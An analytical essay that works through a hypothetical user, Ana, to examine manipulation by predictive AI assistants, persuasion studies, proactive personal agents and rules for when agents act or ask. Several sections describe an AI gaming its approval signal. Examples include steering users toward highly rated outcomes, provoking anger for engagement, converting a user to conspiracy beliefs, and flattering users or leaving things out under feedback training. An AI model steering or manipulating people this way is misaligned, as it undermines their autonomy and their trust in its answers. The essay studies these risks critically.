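Even if the assistant never tells Ana its forecast, it still has to answer her questions. On Wednesday she asks what she should consider before she decides. If the assistant can predict what she will do after each possible answer, then in picking an answer it also picks how likely she is to move, even if everything it tells her is true. If that counts as manipulation, a good enough predictor could not avoid manipulating the people it serves.

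### Three truthful answers

Suppose the assistant has ten true and relevant facts about the offer and could list them in three ways. If it starts with the work and the pay, Ana will accept with probability 0.40. If it alternates between reasons to go and reasons to stay, the probability is 0.25. If it starts with her sister's baby, the probability is 0.07. Among 100 people just like Ana, about 40 would move after reading the first list and 7 after the last, so the order of the facts would change whether about 33 of them move.

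The assistant can also predict the effect of saying nothing. Its original forecast was for a week in which it gave no advice, so silence would leave Ana with a 0.07 chance of accepting, the same as the list that starts with her sister. That doesn't make either choice neutral. If the assistant declined to answer because it expected this to keep her at home, it would be steering her.

A friend who gave Ana the same facts would also have to put one of them first, but would rarely know how the order would affect her, whereas the assistant can predict it. Whether that makes the assistant manipulative depends on what counts as manipulation.

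### Hidden, distorting and indifferent influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts someone's power to decide. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) interprets this definition as requiring that someone intend to hide the influence. On that reading, none of the three lists is manipulative merely because Ana probably wouldn't notice that its order was affecting her. The assistant manipulates her if it puts the work first to make her go and conceals this, but not if it puts the work first for another reason and merely foresees the effect.

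Klenk (2021) objects in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can also be open, as guilt trips often are. If the assistant told Ana every morning how lonely her sister would be, she might see what it was doing and still give in.

On the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, which Graff summarizes, manipulation need not be secret. Manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals that the manipulators themselves accept, such as that beliefs should be true and relevant, and that emotions should help people focus on what matters. Influence that is merely foreseen is therefore never manipulation, and much deliberate influence isn't either. In one of Noggle's examples, someone describes starving children vividly so that the listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Similarly, the assistant could aim for the 0.40 without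 manipulating Ana if it judged that dread was making her underrate the job. It would be manipulating her if its maker earned a fee for every move and it put the pay first to make her overrate the money.

Klenk thinks manipulation is careless influence, though a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls it indifference because "carelessness" made people think of manipulators as lazy. On this view, influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain how the influencer goes about it. People who share fake news to show which group they belong to are therefore manipulating, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. The assistant would be manipulating Ana if it used whichever list got the best ratings from users, even though nobody intended to affect where she lives. It would not be manipulating her if it alternated the reasons because this made them easiest to compare,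 even though it predicted the 0.25.

Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff also discusses, propose that something manipulates a person only if it happens partly because it tends to influence people in that way. This test doesn't refer to reasons or intentions. In Graff's example, Alice feels insecure after looking at photos of her friends' parties, and then buys concert tickets. If her friend Brandon happened to suggest the concert then, he did not manipulate her, because he would have sent the same message anyway. But if a website advertised the concert because its algorithm had learned that people in her state click on such things, the ad's effect on people explains why she saw it.

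Knowing what its answer will do is not enough to make the assistant manipulative under any of these accounts. They differ on whether the list with the best ratings is manipulative, which shows that an account based on intention can miss influence that nobody planned.

### Knowing too much about someone's feelings

Farina (2026), in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, comes closer to objecting to the knowledge itself. AI systems often misread people's emotions, but Farina argues that systems that read them accurately could restrict people's agency.

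1. Well-designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and the behavior that goes with them.
2. Emotions influence practical deliberation, in which people check their motives against their beliefs and desires.
3. So AI systems can interfere with people's deliberation.
4. This kind of deliberation is what justifies calling people autonomous agents.
5. So AI systems can restrict autonomous agency.

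Farina's main example is a content recommender whose task is to keep someone on a platform. It learns that she stays longer when she is angry, and which articles anger her, so it shows her those articles.

The first premise already assumes manipulation, so the argument can't show that accurate knowledge leads to it. Farina responds that a system that can predict someone's behavior from her emotions has a direct way to cause that behavior. But the system also needs a way to provoke the emotion and an objective that leads it to do so. The platform in the example has both, because it controls what Ana sees and has a target for screen time. An assistant with the same knowledge could avoid bringing up the job when she was already upset. Farina accepts that such uses can be good, since people who struggle to control an emotion may want a warning. Whether a system restricts agency therefore depends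 on how it uses its knowledge, which fits Benn and Lazar's view that an inference is not wrong in itself.

The second premise is more worrying on some theories of emotion than on others. According to one theory that Farina describes, a moral judgment is an emotion, and people look for reasons for it afterwards. On that theory, anyone who could control Ana's emotions would control her moral judgments. According to another theory, emotions help people notice what they value. If so, a warm reminder of the baby might help her deliberate better.

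However, the distinction between knowledge and use is a weaker defense of the assistant here than when it kept quiet. Then, it could calculate the 93% and do nothing with it. Once Ana asks for advice, it has to put some fact first. If it knows what effect each order will have, anything in its training that favors one outcome can influence her through the order it chooses.

### Putting autonomy at risk

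Graff doubts that looking for intentions will settle such cases. A company can cause an outcome that no employee intended, and it is controversial whether algorithms intend anything. Graff therefore proposes that online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, unless something outweighs the wrong. Graff models this on negligence, where someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can show that it caused a particular person's cancer.

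Unlike the definitions of manipulation, this view can count an effect as wrong even if the assistant only foresees it. But the effect must threaten autonomy, for which Graff gives two conditions. People must be able to act for good reasons, and their choices must fit their longer-term commitments often enough. Social media can undermine the first by presenting falsehoods as reasons, and the second by prompting people to act on passing moods. Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French, but the website sells her nights out whenever it detects that she feels insecure. One concert would hardly affect her autonomy, but a long series of them would reduce it.

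All of Ana's lists meet the first condition, because they contain only real reasons. Whether they meet the second depends on how the assistant picks the list. If it puts the work first because a bad day has left her restless, she may accept for a reason that no longer motivates her by Monday. Moving to another city can also affect her other commitments far more than a concert can. The alternating list raises her chance of accepting from 0.07 to 0.25, but perhaps only because it reminds her of things she had overlooked, so the size of an effect does not show whether it threatens her autonomy.

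Graff's other requirement, that the influencer could refrain, needs adjusting for an assistant. An assistant can't refrain from all influence, since silence affects Ana too. It can only avoid the riskier ways of answering.

The comparison with asbestos also depends on evidence. People know asbestos is dangerous because researchers have counted the cancers, whereas Graff mainly uses illustrative examples and leaves a full review to later work. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The largest recent experiments measure how far AI changes what people think and do, which is simpler than measuring its effect on their autonomy.

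### How far AI moves people

AI can now out-persuade experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them about 13 points more than the unrelated chat.

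In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. When they contacted participants in the opinion studies again after a median of 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

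The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It normally wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Knowing the individual may matter less, since Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that customized AI messages are much more persuasive than a single generic one. This is evidence against Farina's direct route from knowledge to control, at least for political opinions.

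These AI systems had instructions to persuade, and participants had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden influence in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for general tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

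| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from no effect. One reason is that the persuasive chatbot never raised basic income with 40% of the people who had it. But even among the rest, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People with the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely than other participants to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

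Ana is less protected than these participants, because she would bring up the job herself. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to her case. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a more positive view to some of them and a balanced view to the rest. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted answer can have a modest but lasting effect on someone who has agreed to discuss the question.

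None of these experiments compared different orders of the same true facts, or involved a decision like Ana's. The 33-point gap between her lists is probably unrealistically large, since it exceeds the effect of a whole conversation designed to persuade. But even a small gap would matter for a widely used assistant. If the order of a list changed 2 in every 100 decisions, it would change 20,000 decisions among a million users.

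### What training on approval rewards

An assistant can learn to steer people even if nobody tells it to. Suppose its developer trains it on the ratings that users give a month after a big decision, such as whether to move. People who stayed give an average of 4.6 stars, and people who moved give 4.1 because they are still unpacking. If Ana moves with probability p, her expected rating is 4.6 − 0.5p.

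| What the list does | Chance that Ana accepts | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with the work and the pay | 0.40 | 4.400 |
| Alternates between the two sides | 0.25 | 4.475 |
| Starts with her sister | 0.07 | 4.565 |

Training would favor the list that starts with her sister, although the ratings don't measure whether moving would be better for her in the long run. The assistant would not need to make a forecast, because it could learn from many users that such lists earn more stars. On Klenk's account this is manipulation, because the ratings, rather than an aim of revealing reasons, explain the order.

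The problem is worse if the assistant can also change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at time t by θₜ. The person's current state determines how they score what the AI does, and the AI's actions can change that state. A system that maximizes approval as it goes along maximizes the expected value of

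R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

where R(θₜ) is the score that the person gives at time t. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, then T steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100(T − 1), or 100(T − 2). This is positive whenever T is greater than 2, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

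Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to an objective that judges everything that happened only by the person's final state. People compare answers after reading them, so a model can gain by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. If the objective uses the person's initial preferences instead, the system may keep people as they were. An assistant trained this way might keep Ana where she is because she has stayed put for ten years. Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

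### Rules for a neutral answer

The assistant could be required to write its answer without consulting its forecast of what Ana will do. This rule follows from Pepp and colleagues' test. If the assistant would have written the same list whatever its effect, the effect does not explain the list, just as Alice's insecurity did not explain Brandon's message. A developer could enforce the rule by giving the program that writes answers no access to the program that makes forecasts.

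But the rule fails if training has already shaped how the assistant writes. A model that learned from the star ratings would put the sister first without using any forecast, so the developer would also have to stop rewarding answers for the choices people make after reading them. The rule can also prevent the assistant from using helpful predictions. If it could predict that a particular wording would make Ana panic, it would be odd to forbid it from choosing a calmer one.

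Putting the facts in random order would also prevent the assistant from choosing a list for its effect, so it couldn't favor one outcome. If it chose among the three lists with equal probability, Ana's overall chance of accepting would be (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.07)/3, or 0.24. But Ana would still read only one list, and its random order could determine whether she moves to another city.

The assistant could also let Ana choose the format, such as costs first or two columns. The order would then reflect her own way of thinking, and she would know why she was seeing it. However, the assistant could still steer her through the formats it offers, and she wouldn't know how each one would affect her. Telling her those forecasts could itself change her decision. And if she asked for the most important things first, the assistant would have to decide what was important. This approach works best when Ana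 has chosen one format in advance for all her decisions, because neither she nor the assistant can then tailor it to this one.

The most ambitious rule is to give the answer that Ana would endorse if she saw the alternatives. This would prevent many abuses, since she would be unlikely to endorse a list designed to earn its author a fee. But her endorsement may depend on how the list affects her. She may prefer the list that started with the work if she moves and is happy, or the one that started with her sister if she stays and is happy. Asking her beforehand is not completely reliable either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about someone who longs to be a poet but would hate the life.

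They therefore consider a stricter standard, on which an AI's way of acting must be at least as good as doing nothing by the lights of every state the person might come to be in. In symbols,

EUθ(acting) ≥ EUθ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EUθ is the expected value as judged by someone in state θ. Suppose one possible Ana would be glad to have moved and another would be glad to have stayed, and both care only about where she ends up. Any list that makes her more likely to accept than silence does is worse for the second Ana. The assistant could then say nothing, or start with her sister, since both leave her chance of accepting at 0.07. This standard protects her from unwanted influence, but it also treats the outcome of silence as the right one.

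Both possible Anas might also want to have heard the facts before deciding, whatever the outcome. If they cared about this enough, the alternating list could pass the endorsement rule. A better version of the rule would therefore ask whether Ana accepts the method of choosing the list, rather than whether she likes its result. She could accept alternating reasons because they are easier to compare, without knowing which way they would move her. Asking her about the method while she is considering the job offer could influence her decision, so the assistant could show her several lists about a phone contract months earlier and, when the offer came, use the method she had accepted.

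## What an assistant should do when it can anticipate a choice

When Ana asks for advice, the assistant can try not to steer her, for instance by listing reasons in a way she accepted in advance. But companies now sell assistants that start work before anyone asks. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents, AI programs that work through a person's mail, calendar and other accounts, often while that person is doing something else. Such an agent could find Ana a removal company or write her refusal before she had decided whether to move.

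### What Dots and Muse do unasked

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". A dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. It might also keep looking for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences.

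Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person mentioned only once. For example, it can turn a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or remember their friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

Both companies require approval for some steps. Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and shows them a record of everything it has done and plans to do. According to OpenAI's release notes for November 2026, before a dot pays with ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the seller, the items and the total, and authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Dots can also look through connected apps between conversations, but *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that this work is read-only.

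Much of this can be done without predicting anyone's decisions, as when a dot notices that a television has become cheaper. But choosing apartments to suit someone requires predicting what they will like, and users don't approve each apartment the agent leaves out. If Ana's agent left out every apartment in the new city, a rule that she must approve purchases would not help her notice.

OpenAI's most direct forecast of a user's behavior is in Codex, its coding tool. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a new feature called composer predictions, which suggests the user's next message. The suggestion appears in the message box, and the user can press Tab to accept it, but the message isn't sent until the user sends it. The feature is still in testing and is on by default, so these users see a forecast of what they will say without having asked for one, though usually little is at stake.

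### The companies' rules for their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI tells them to work out what a user is trying to achieve and, when a request is unclear, to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. A model that acts for someone should stay within an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it has to stop for approval. It must never "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own".

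In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, its AI model, Anthropic writes that Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards while respecting "their right to make decisions within their own purview", including decisions it would not make itself. Claude should do only what people have asked and authorized it to do. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid waiting for an answer, such as by making its choices easy to reverse. However, Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

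Under either set of rules, an assistant should not decline Ana's job for her. But neither document has a rule about forecasting what a particular user will choose, who may see the forecast, or how long an assistant may keep it.

The rules about inferring what people want don't cover this case. They apply when the assistant has to interpret an instruction Ana has given, such as "sort out Friday", but the 93% forecast is about an instruction she may never give. A model that looks for underlying goals could mistake the forecast for one of her goals and start helping her to stay.

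### When to act and when to ask

Suppose that Ana usually takes the train to visit her parents at Christmas. Non-refundable tickets have just gone on sale for €200, and the assistant predicts that she will want one. It can buy the ticket now or ask her first. Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking, including the interruption. Buying without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c but prevents the mistake. A rule that considers only Ana's welfare therefore tells the assistant to ask when

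(1 − p)L > c

If L is €200 and c is €1, the break-even point is p = 0.995.

| Probability that she wants the ticket | Expected loss from buying without asking | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | €10.00 | Ask |
| 0.99 | €2.00 | Ask |
| 0.999 | €0.20 | Buy |

Under the same rule, the assistant should ask about the job. If losing an offer she wanted would cost Ana €10,000, as supposed earlier, the assistant would need to be more than 99.99% sure of its prediction before skipping a question that costs €1 to ask.

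Making an action reversible can help more than improving the forecast. If Ana could cancel the train ticket for €5, the assistant could buy it whenever p was above 0.8. A wrong suggestion does even less harm, because the user can ignore it. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, about an earlier feature that offered unprompted suggestions, warns that users may get tips for a project they have already finished.

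High probabilities are hard to verify. A forecaster that is right 99% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 forecasts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time makes about one. The rule treats these two forecasters differently, but the assistant may have data on only ten of Ana's Christmases, which is too few to tell which kind it is. Its developer could check similar forecasts across many users, although the errors might fall mostly on unusual people. We have little reason to trust such figures from current models, since even the most confident forecasts in the study of phone use were usually wrong.

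The calculation also assumes that Ana reads the question. If she reads only a share r of the assistant's requests and approves the rest unread, asking prevents only r(1 − p)L of the expected loss. At p = 0.95 and r = 0.05, this is 50 cents, which is less than the cost of asking. An assistant that asks about everything can train people to approve its requests without reading them, including the important ones.

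### Permission and standing permission

Under the welfare rule, Ana's answer matters only as evidence of what she wants, so it matters less as forecasts improve. People who think authorization matters in itself reject this. Ana has not declined the job until she says so, and an assistant that buys the ticket at p = 0.999 has likewise spent her money on a decision she has not made. A better forecast only makes it more likely that she would have agreed.

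The rule could allow for this by giving authorization a value of its own, w, so that the assistant asks when (1 − p)L + w > c. If w is €2 and asking costs €1, the assistant should ask even when it is certain of the answer. Someone who considers authorization a right may reject this version too, because it implies that enough inconvenience would justify acting without Ana's approval. But few people want to approve the removal of every spam message. Ana can accept her spam filter and still object to the unapproved ticket, because she agreed to the filter when she set it up.

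Standing permission lets an assistant act on a decision the user has already made. If Ana tells the assistant in January to buy her Christmas ticket when the price falls below €220, and the price does so in October, the assistant needs a forecast only to judge whether this year might be an exception. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of Dots can set their preferences through Custom Rules. Users of Muse can let it read their mail but not send any.

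Ana could also authorize the assistant to act on its forecasts by telling it to buy anything it is sure she will want, much as she might let a friend order for her in a restaurant. But she can't foresee everything such a broad permission will cover, so the assistant should read it narrowly. If she gave it while talking about groceries, it doesn't cover a car, however sure the assistant is that she will want one. She should also be able to withdraw it at any time. A setting that the company switched on and Ana never noticed doesn't count as her permission.

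### Shopping by prediction

In the mid-2010s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein surveyed people about what he calls predictive shopping. He asked them to imagine an online bookseller that knows their tastes well enough to predict which books they will buy, sends them those books, and charges their credit card. Only a minority said they would join such a program, and even fewer approved of a seller enrolling them without asking.

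The gap between the two answers suggests that permission matters to some people regardless of which books arrive. But most people also rejected the program when they could choose whether to join, so a lack of permission can't be their only objection. Some may have doubted the forecasts. Others may enjoy choosing books, though few people enjoy choosing paper towels. When people enjoy choosing, asking benefits them, so under the welfare rule the seller should always ask.

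In his 2015 book *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose can itself be paternalistic. If Ana doesn't want to think about paper towels, an assistant that makes her pick a brand every month overrides her wishes in the name of her autonomy. This is a good reason to let her give the assistant standing permission, but not to assume she has. The surveys are also about ten years old, and respondents were judging an imaginary service, so people who have used a personal agent for a few months might answer differently.

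### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors sometimes have to rely on a prediction of what a patient would want because they can't ask the patient. If a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, relatives usually try to decide as the patient would have. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies that gave patients and their chosen or likely decision-makers the same hypothetical scenarios. The decision-makers predicted the patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time.

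The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient wants. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version that would train a language model on the patient's own writing and other records. They argue that this version could predict more accurately and would reflect the patient's own values more closely.

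The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected that the original predictor would rely on bare statistics about groups, which is like blaming Jake for the stolen phone because he is a man. Earp and colleagues' version partly answers this objection because it would use evidence about the individual. But the tests of digital twins suggest that even a model that had read everything the patient ever wrote might still draw mostly on what people have in common.

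Jakob Mainz pointed out that a patient may want a certain treatment and also want nobody to use an algorithm to choose it. Even a correct prediction of the first preference would not satisfy the second. People could settle this by saying in advance whether they would want doctors to use a predictor. In a survey of American outpatients that Wendler and colleagues published in 2016, most supported using one.

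The case for prediction is stronger in a hospital than in Ana's situation because the patient cannot answer and withholding treatment is also a decision. If Ana were in surgery when the job offer was due to expire, her assistant would face a similar problem, but it could still ask the employer for another week before trying to guess her answer.

### Limits on a predictive assistant

Ana can usually say what she wants, so her assistant can follow stricter rules than a doctor in an emergency. The most basic is that a choice she states overrides one the assistant predicts. If she says on Thursday that she is taking the job, it should help her accept, even if it thinks there is a 60% chance that she will back out. This could cost her money, because people sometimes go back on what they have announced, as the students in the cooperation game did. The assistant can still prepare for that while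 following her decision. It can look for a removal van that she can cancel, or tell her the cancellation fee and let her decide whether to wait. If she once told it to ignore anything she decides after midnight and then makes a decision at that hour, two of her own instructions conflict, and the assistant can ask her in the morning which one she meant.

The assistant also should not hide options because Ana is unlikely to choose them. Suppose she has a 50% chance of choosing one particular flat and a 5% chance of choosing each of ten others. Leaving out any one of the ten seems safe, but if the assistant leaves out all ten, there is a 50% chance that it has removed the flat she would have chosen. She might then take the likeliest flat, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it was. Nobody can read thousands of listings, so an assistant has to select. It can apply limits that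 Ana has stated, such as a maximum rent, put the likeliest flats first, and let her see the rest whenever she wants. The forecast would still influence her through the order, but she could find every flat that met her own conditions.

A third rule is to disclose forecasts only on request, because hearing one can change a decision and some people would rather not know. Under this rule, OpenAI would show composer predictions only to people who had turned them on. But people can't ask for a warning about something they don't expect. If Ben's assistant foresaw that he would probably drink at the office party, keeping quiet would not seem respectful. He could ask in advance for such warnings, and the assistant could mention the free bar without giving him a percentage. It should also tell all its users that it makes forecasts, since otherwise they would not know to ask. Naito and Shirado's experiments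 suggest that knowing this may affect how some people choose, but secrecy would leave them with no control.

An assistant should not share its forecasts about Ana with other people without her permission, since an employer or a landlord could use them against her. This rule would sometimes prevent useful sharing, such as telling her sister whether to look for another babysitter. But Ana can allow that, and often other people can wait for her to decide. Permission is weak protection, however, when companies reward people for giving it. If careful drivers share their forecasts in return for cheaper insurance, insurers may assume the worst about everyone who refuses. The law may therefore need to ban some uses even when people consent.

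The company that makes the assistant should count as another party when it uses a forecast for its other businesses. Meta promises that Muse does not share people's conversations, or the data stored on its dedicated computer, with Meta's advertising systems. Ana would need the same promise about anything Meta inferred from either. OpenAI lets eligible American businesses create agents that answer customers' questions, so one company could run software for both Ana and a business selling to her. An assistant can also reveal a forecast through its actions. If it asks Ana's landlord about renewing her lease before she has decided about the job, he can infer the forecast.

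Finally, Ana should be able to inspect and correct the assistant's model of her. Otherwise, an outdated assumption that she likes to stay put could shape the help she gets for years. Caswell reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that OpenAI's new memory system, Dreaming, combines information from past conversations and updates it automatically, and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. Muse's users can tell it to forget specific things, but forgetting a fact may not remove the conclusions drawn from it. If Ana deleted the choir from the assistant's memory, the assistant could still make much the same forecast from the weekly rehearsals in her calendar.

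Ana may not be able to see the assistant's whole model of her, because a language model's forecasts don't come from a readable list of beliefs. But the assistant could show her the main evidence it used and let her add that she is tired of staying put. She might correct the model until it was flattering and inaccurate, but its forecasts are supposed to serve her, and she would suffer most of the harm if they got worse. A bank's model of whether she will repay a loan needs a different rule, because the bank would lose money if she could rewrite it.

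### Keeping people able to decide

An assistant could follow all these rules and still leave Ana worse at making decisions. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that when people use AI in skilled work such as medicine and finance, its advice can weaken both their competence and the authenticity of their values.

AI systems can threaten competence because they rarely give any sign that they are about to fail. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognize when a patient's breathing will spoil a scan, but a bad AI recommendation can look just like a good one. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning users when a case is unlike those in the system's training data. Ana's assistant might have predicted hundreds of her purchases but never a move to another city. If she asked for its forecast about the job, it could also warn her that it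 had never predicted such a move.

They also recommend giving people work of their own instead of having them correct a machine's. In a study they cite, consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their report than when they wrote it themselves. In a breast cancer study, a radiologist and an AI system read scans separately, and a patient was referred for more tests if either found something suspicious. This detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists and took less work. Ana could similarly write down her own reasons for and against the job before reading the assistant's. The comparison is imperfect because she can't check whether she should move with further tests, as doctors can check for cancer.

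The threat to authenticity is that people's values may change without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favored one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to shift toward that side. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% noticed when it contradicted their opinion. An assistant that filled Ana's message box with the reply it expected from her could influence her in the same way, even if it was designed only to save her time.

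Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values is authentic only if the person could become aware of it, because otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are. They don't think every loss of skill matters. A programmer who forgets how to write some kinds of code may still achieve more with AI than before. Similarly, Ana might lose nothing important if she forgot how to find cheap train tickets, but it would be much worse if she could no longer work out where she wanted to live.

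### Following intentions that the assistant has shaped

Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, aims at systems that do what people intend. *Agency engineering*, a blog post, argues that this is not enough. People's intentions depend heavily on their culture, the groups they belong to and the information they receive. Powerful AI will change all of these, so it can change what people want even if it does what they ask. Afterwards, they may not be able to tell whether they approve of the result because it is good or because their values have changed.

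Suppose Ana tells her assistant that she likes her life as it is. It renews her choir membership, finds her a better flat nearby and keeps her evenings free for her sister, and she approves every step. Ten years later, she would not consider moving away for a job. The assistant has helped shape her wish to stay, even though it never hid an option or acted without her permission.

One commenter on the post argued that a truly aligned AI would protect people from such effects, so the argument applies only to systems that seem aligned. The author answered that nobody understands how people form intentions well enough to specify what the AI should protect. This is a real difficulty, but the argument needs some way to distinguish harmful influence from ordinary influence. Ana's sister and her choir have also changed what she wants, and few people would say they have taken away her agency. Buijsman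 and colleagues' condition offers a partial test, since Ana can judge a change in herself only if she can notice it.

The post suggests deciding which rights and freedoms people value most and making them fixed rules, though another commenter doubted that anyone could write such complicated rules well. Fixed rules about single decisions would not have prevented Ana's gradual change. It might help if her standing permissions expired every year and the assistant showed her what she had said she wanted when she first gave them. Renewing them would take her a few minutes, and she might find that some no longer suited her.
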